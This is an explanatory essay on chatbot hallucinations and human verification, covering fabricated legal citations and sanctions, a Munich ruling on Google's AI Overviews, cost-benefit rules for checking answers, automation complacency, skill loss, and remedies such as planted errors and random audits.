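Ignorance may explain the early cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that ChatGPT had generated these too. The copies were worthless as evidence because they came from the same source as the citations.

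People can fail to check an answer even when they know the risk. An Alabama lawyer learned that he had cited a made-up precedent and promised not to do it again, then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", according to a justice quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Scientists skip the check too. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis by Russinovich and colleagues that found at least two probably invented references in about one in 20 papers at two computer science conferences in 2025. The automated checks that found them cost a few cents per paper.

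These cases don't prove that most professionals skip easy checks, because the database leaves out lawyers who look up their citations, and nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI contain no errors. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." New cases also fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes largely to better models and tools.

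Some of that fall may reflect errors that are harder to spot. In February, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Looking up the case cannot catch these errors, because the case exists. Hicks recommends reading the case carefully to check whether it supports the point, and using a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, to check whether it is still good law.

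These slower checks are harder to justify if only the lawyer's own losses count. Suppose 2 percent of citations are faulty, half because the case is invented and half because it doesn't support the point. After a lookup has removed the invented cases, about 1 percent of the remaining citations are faulty. If reading a case takes 15 minutes, the lawyer spends 25 hours, worth $7,500, to find each misstatement and avoid a typical payment of $3,000. But the client could lose the case because of one misstatement, so courts have good reason to require the reading anyway.

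Courts have little patience with the argument that most of a lawyer's citations are accurate. In the New York case *LeTennier*, a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations argued that 90 percent of the citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court was unimpressed and imposed a $5,000 penalty for the fabrications. Even at 98 percent accuracy, a brief with 20 citations would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one bad citation, if errors were independent.

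### Who bears the loss

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on whose loss L measures. If an error takes up 30 minutes of the user's time and five hours of other people's, a check at 98 percent accuracy is worthwhile when everyone's time is counted, but not when only the user's is. Workers may skip checks for this reason. Axios mentions research from March 2026 in which service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

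Invented citations take up a lot of opposing lawyers' and judges' time. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, complained that he had "scant resources to spare" for finding them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Courts can make the person who skipped the check pay for that time. One ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel had spent on AI fabrications, UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports. In October 2026, a New York federal judge awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered another attorney's false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

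In those cases the user bears the consequences. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich instead held the provider responsible, after Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams, apparently because the system confused them with other companies. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, explains that the court held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. For two decades, German courts had held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement.

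Google argued that users were responsible for checking the results of AI Overviews, but a German court rejected this, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. The court also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if people generally regarded it as unreliable, according to *German ruling declares Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews* (2026).

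The checking rule supports the court on this point. Someone who reads that a publisher runs scams can buy from another one, so a false summary does the reader almost no harm, and a three-minute check isn't worth the effort. The publisher bears nearly all of the loss but cannot check what other people read. Google can also correct a summary once for everyone, while 10,000 readers checking it for three minutes each would take 500 hours in total.

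One argument against liability is that Google cannot have people check every summary, and if it pays for errors but earns little from each correct summary, it may withhold many correct ones. The ruling is also preliminary and comes from a regional court, and Google was set to appeal in June, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

### How to state an accuracy target

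Under the checking rule, people can reasonably use a chatbot's answers unchecked only if its error rate is below c / (d × L). With a three-minute check that always works, that limit is 30 percent if an error wastes 10 minutes, 1 percent if it wastes 5 hours and 0.01 percent if it wastes 500 hours. A chatbot that is right 98 percent of the time meets only the first limit. Confirming that a chatbot meets the last one would take about 30,000 test answers without a mistake, so for questions with that much at stake, requiring a check is more realistic than promising that level of accuracy.

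A developer should therefore set separate targets for errors of different severity. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about a collection of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. Half of the hallucinations were moderate and five were alarming, so at most five responses contained an alarming one. The test was small, but it shows that the rate of alarming errors can be less than half the overall rate. A developer could lower the overall rate by removing trivial errors and still leave all the alarming ones.

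A target should also give the error rate per claim as well as per answer, because someone who copies one date from an answer needs only that date to be right, while someone who forwards the whole answer to a client needs every claim to be right. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found that faulty responses from Google's Gemini contained four hallucinations on average, while faulty responses from ChatGPT contained an average of 1.5. Two tools with the same error rate per answer can therefore have very different rates per claim.

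Finally, the target should reflect how the chatbot compares with the source people would otherwise use. Suppose searching a medicine's leaflet takes five minutes and gives a wrong impression once in 1,000 times, while asking a chatbot takes one minute and gives a wrong answer 20 times in 1,000. The chatbot saves four minutes per question but adds 19 errors per 1,000 questions, so it is the better choice only if an error does less harm than losing about three and a half hours. A wrong dose can easily do more harm than that. For other questions, the alternative is worse than the chatbot. Many people who represent themselves in court use AI because they cannot get a lawyer, and without it some of them might do no legal research at all.

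A target for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines might be that, on a random sample of users' questions, no more than one answer in 1,000 contains an error that could cause serious harm and no more than one claim in 100 contains any error. The target might also require that neither rate be higher than that of people who spend five minutes with the leaflet. Testing the limit on serious errors would take about 3,000 answers with no such error, and testing the comparison would mean giving the same questions to people with leaflets.

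## What rare errors do to attention and skill

The rule for when to check an answer assumes a fixed chance of catching an error. In practice that chance depends on the person checking, and it can fall after long use of a system that is nearly always right. The person may pay less attention, check less often as their trust grows, and lose the knowledge that would have helped them notice an error.

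### Missing what rarely appears

Psychologists have studied how rarity affects attention mostly with pictures. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect because prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

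Experts, too, miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. The settings also differed in that no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory readings, but that should, if anything, have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic.

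People are also more likely to miss a target if that kind of target is rare. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time, that 2 percent includes many kinds of error, some of them very rare. If it confuses two people with the same name once in 1,000 answers, users get almost no practice at noticing that mistake.

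Part of the low-prevalence effect is a reasonable response to rarity. Suppose a reader feels some level of doubt about each answer. These levels follow one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the same width but a mean two standard deviations higher. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong. To misjudge as few answers as possible, the reader should call an answer wrong only when their level of doubt is more than (1 − p) / p times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one. The table shows the result for a reader whose ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same.

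| Share of answers that are wrong | Required ratio | Wrong answers missed | Right answers called wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 49 | 83% | 0.2% |

In the running example, this reader would miss about 17 of the 20 errors and mistake 1 or 2 correct answers for errors. If they used the threshold that suits a 50 percent error rate, they would miss only 3 errors but mistake about 155 correct answers for errors.

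The strict threshold stops making sense when doubt leads to a check and an error would do real harm. If a check costs c, always works and prevents a loss of L, the required ratio becomes

(1 − p) / p × c / (L − c)

If a check takes three minutes and a missed error loses 150 minutes, the threshold is 49 × 3 / 147, or 1. The reader should then doubt an answer as readily as if half of all answers were wrong. A reader who keeps the strict threshold out of habit will miss errors worth catching.

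Other studies attribute misses to lapses rather than thresholds. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a hasty response. This suggests that some laboratory misses are response errors made in haste, which would matter little to someone reading a chatbot's answer at their own pace.

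The percentages from these experiments do not apply to factual questions, because someone who looks long enough can often see a tumour but cannot spot a wrong birthday just by rereading it. Chatbot users probably share the tendency to stop looking too early, which for them means never opening a source.

### Watching a system that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who supervise a machine while doing other work. In four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, 40 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

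After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing what it had missed. Some of them had a routine that was consistently poor, so high accuracy alone cannot explain the result. The routine's steady performance seems to have dulled their attention. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, participants did it very well, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

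This kind of neglect is called automation complacency. A related term, automation bias, means using a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. In a 1999 flight simulation study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants missed events when the computer gave no alert, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied a situation closer to that of using a very accurate chatbot. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also declined with experience and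 was worst on the most demanding displays.

Like these participants, most chatbot users are in the middle of other work when they ask a question. They can check an answer an hour later because it stays on the screen, while a pilot may have only seconds to catch a fault. But pilots have instruments in front of them that can reveal the fault, and chatbot users usually have to find the evidence themselves.

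Experiments with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, suggest that people who do check may still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without obvious failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

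Better displays may not stop people from missing errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a log of an agent's steps. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Trust before and after a visible error

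A user's trust depends on the errors they notice, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose someone checks one in ten of the 1,000 answers at random and finds 2 of the 20 errors. If they count every unchecked answer as right, the chatbot seems 99.8 percent accurate. If they therefore start checking only one answer in 50, they will find an error about once in 2,500 questions, and the chatbot will seem 99.96 percent accurate even though it has not improved. They would get the true figure of 98 percent by counting only the answers they checked, since they found 2 errors in the first 100 checks.

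How much should the first error lower a user's trust? One simple estimate of the error rate, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

(errors found + 1) / (answers checked + 2)

After 98 checks without an error, the estimated error rate is 1 percent. If the next check finds an error, the estimate rises to about 2 percent and returns to 1 percent only after 99 more correct answers. A first error is therefore a good reason to double the estimate, but users have little reason to abandon the chatbot because of it.

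People's reactions to errors in automated systems vary in strength. In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. Their trust fell when a fault occurred and then recovered gradually. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human.

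Other people hardly react when an automated aid fails. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments in which students could let an aid sort letters from numbers. Only 35 to 50 percent used it before it failed, but that share did not fall afterward. In a follow-up, a third of the pilots kept using the aid the whole time it was failing.

For chatbots, most of the evidence comes from surveys and single sessions. In a study of 115 participants, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), frequent users reported more trust than infrequent ones, but people who trust a chatbot may use it more. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed people during a writing session with a language model. On a seven-point scale, their trust in the model rose by an average of 0.111 points with each exchange, while their confidence in their own ability fell by 0.115. At those rates, ten exchanges would move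 each rating by about a point. Ratings on a seven-point scale can't keep changing that fast for months, so the result is weak evidence about long-term trust.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and found no sign that trust reduces checking. Sixty-seven percent agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01 (95 percent interval −0.15 to 0.17). When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04). These results make a strong link unlikely but do not rule out a weak one.

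People's accounts of their own checking may also be wrong. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that some participants who claimed to verify a model's output completely had accepted its summaries uncritically. Studies that observe behaviour find that people with more trust check less. Yazan and colleagues found this among chatbot users, and Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, found that operators who trusted the automation more were worse at monitoring it. Researchers would need to follow the same chatbot users for months to learn whether trust reduces checking over time, and *Calibrated Trust* calls for such studies.

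At work, people may skip checks for reasons other than trust. *When humans stop thinking*, the research by Le and Kunz on service workers that Axios mentions, describes six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two of the posts contradicted the information participants had, for example by saying the shop was open around the clock. Some participants had to verify everything and justify their decisions to a manager, while others had to do only a basic check, with no review.

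Participants who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent. Each extra point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting one wrong post by about 75 percent and the other by about 60 percent, but had no detectable effect on accepting the correct posts. A second experiment with 160 retail workers gave a similar result, and their years of experience made no detectable difference. In a later experiment on refund requests, low accountability clearly increased complacency only when the procedure was complicated and the workload was heavy.

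Le and Kunz call the lack of accountability the primary driver of complacency, but their evidence is limited. Their analysis relied on how accountable participants said they felt, and those answers may reflect how conscientious the participants already were. In the first experiment, this feeling and earlier experience with AI together explained only 7 percent of the variation in complacency. The participants also acted out a scenario in one sitting, so the experiments cannot show whether real workers grow more careless over time.

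### Skills that go unused

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But operators who seldom do the work by hand lose the skill, and they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened and the work requires more skill than normal. The first operators of an automated plant can manage because they learned the job by hand, which their successors may never have done. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the most spending on training.

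In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on how people perform with different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance while the system worked and tended to reduce workload. When the system failed, people with more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. A chatbot that gives a finished answer is closer to that kind of automation than a search engine that lists pages. However, the experiments mainly measured what people did at the moment of failure, so they are weak evidence about how skills fade over months.

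A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* provides more direct evidence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

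Lost skill is one explanation, but the study compared different patients at different times. Examinations at the centres, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the earlier 28.4 percent. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, so something besides skill, such as the mix of patients, had probably changed. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, so the results might differ for trainees.

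Finding a polyp is a visual skill that these doctors practise daily, whereas answering factual questions takes knowledge and the ability to find and judge sources. Chatbot users might lose some of both. Someone who no longer looks up tax rules may forget roughly what the thresholds are, and so miss a figure that is ten times too high. But many users never had the knowledge, and they may learn more from a chatbot than they lose by relying on it.

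### The case for depending on others

People constantly rely on sources they cannot check, usually for good reasons. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be more rational to defer to an expert than to think for oneself. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. If the authors must trust one another, it is unreasonable to demand that readers verify everything. Few people could confirm that their medicine works or recalculate a tide table, and someone who refused to trust either would know less and make more mistakes.

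The same argument can justify relying on a chatbot even if skills fade. Suppose someone would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong without the chatbot and 20 wrong with it, and that after some years of dependence they would get 200 wrong on their own. They would still make fewer errors than before, as long as they answered less than 44 percent of their questions without the chatbot. They may also become worse at noticing its mistakes, but even if they notice none, 20 errors is far fewer than 100. Most people with a calculator accept a similar loss in their ability to do long division.

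The argument is weaker for groups, because people who rely on the same chatbot share its mistakes. Suppose five colleagues answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on about 9 questions in 1,000. If all five instead repeat the answers of one chatbot that is wrong 2 percent of the time, the majority is wrong on 20. The group makes more than twice as many errors, even though each person makes one-fifth as many. Real colleagues also share some misconceptions, which narrows the gap, but they can still correct each other when their knowledge comes from different sources.

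Trust in an expert also rests on more than average accuracy. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts, including their track records, whether other experts agree, their credentials and their possible biases. A chatbot with an excellent overall track record can still have a poor one on the subject at hand, and a second chatbot may agree with it only because both make the same mistake.

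Dependence is safer when people can check an answer against an independent source. A calculator user can estimate the result or borrow another calculator, and a patient can read the leaflet in the medicine box. A source is not independent if its author copied the information from a chatbot, so the growth of AI-written web pages could weaken this safeguard even for careful users.

Corrections also need to reach the people who rely on a source. Everyone who opens an encyclopedia article sees the same text, so one reader who spots a mistake can have it fixed for all. Chatbot conversations are private, and correcting an error in one may not change the answers other people get, or even those the same person gets in the next conversation. Pyae suggests designing chatbots so that a user's corrections last, though this would help other users only if the developer checked and shared them.

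Finally, it matters whether the user discovers a mistake in time to fix it. Someone who gets the wrong opening hours for a museum can come back the next day, but someone who gets the wrong deadline for an appeal may learn of the mistake only when the court rejects the papers. Even if the chatbot is equally accurate on both questions and the user is equally unable to judge its answers, relying on it for the deadline is much more dangerous.

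### Planted errors, practice and audits

If people miss errors because they are rare, one remedy is to plant more of them deliberately. Airport security services in many countries do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot a fake weapon are told immediately that it was a test, and those who miss too many must retrain.

Laboratory tests of this idea have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not help readers find more cancers than having two people read each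 image.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had better results in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, students searched 250 displays for a letter T, which appeared in 10 percent of them. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent.

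However, the benefit did not spread to other targets. When students had to look for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding O. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often and did not inspect more of the display, which may explain why. Planting wrong dates in a chatbot's answers might therefore teach users to look harder at dates without helping them notice invented quotations.

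Planted errors would also be a nuisance with a very accurate chatbot. In the first experiment, the extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent. To reach 25 percent with 1,000 answers and 20 real errors, a designer would have to add 307 false answers. Reaching 5 percent would take only about 32, though nobody knows whether that would be enough. Each planted error would also have to be revealed before anyone could use it, because the test is meant to keep people from relying on false answers.

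Planting errors is a more practical way to measure how well a team checks answers, but it can overstate the team's performance. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on an AI system that answers questions from a database. The researchers planted 480 errors of eight kinds in correct answers. Checks based on fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kinds they covered, and checks by an AI judge stopped 70 to 90 percent. But the same checks stopped only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that the model produced by itself. These checkers were programs, but people may have the same difficulty, because planted errors include only mistakes that somebody has thought of.

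Random audits measure real errors rather than planted ones. If 2 percent of answers are wrong, a person who audits 50 of their 1,000 answers has a 36 percent chance of finding no errors, so one person's audit is weak evidence. If 100 employees each did the same, their firm would find about 100 errors in 5,000 answers, enough to place the error rate between about 1.6 and 2.4 percent. If the staff had also caught 60 percent of planted errors, the firm could estimate that about 8 wrong answers in 1,000 go uncaught. It should expect the true figure to be higher, because real errors are harder to catch than planted ones.

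Audits may also make people check more carefully. If an employee passes on 20 wrong answers and an auditor rechecks a random 5 percent of the employee's work, the auditor has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the errors. Experiments by Le and Kunz suggest that auditors should check whether the results are right. Complacent participants were less inclined to accept false output when they were accountable for the outcome than when they were accountable for following the proper process.

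Occasionally handing work back to people could preserve their attention and skill, but the effect may be brief. In a flight simulation with 54 students, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* found that participants detected more malfunctions while they had manual control, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. A chatbot user could similarly research one question in 20, chosen at random, before looking at the chatbot's answer. At five minutes per researched question, this would take about four hours for every 1,000 questions asked, and comparing the results with the chatbot's answers would serve as a random audit.
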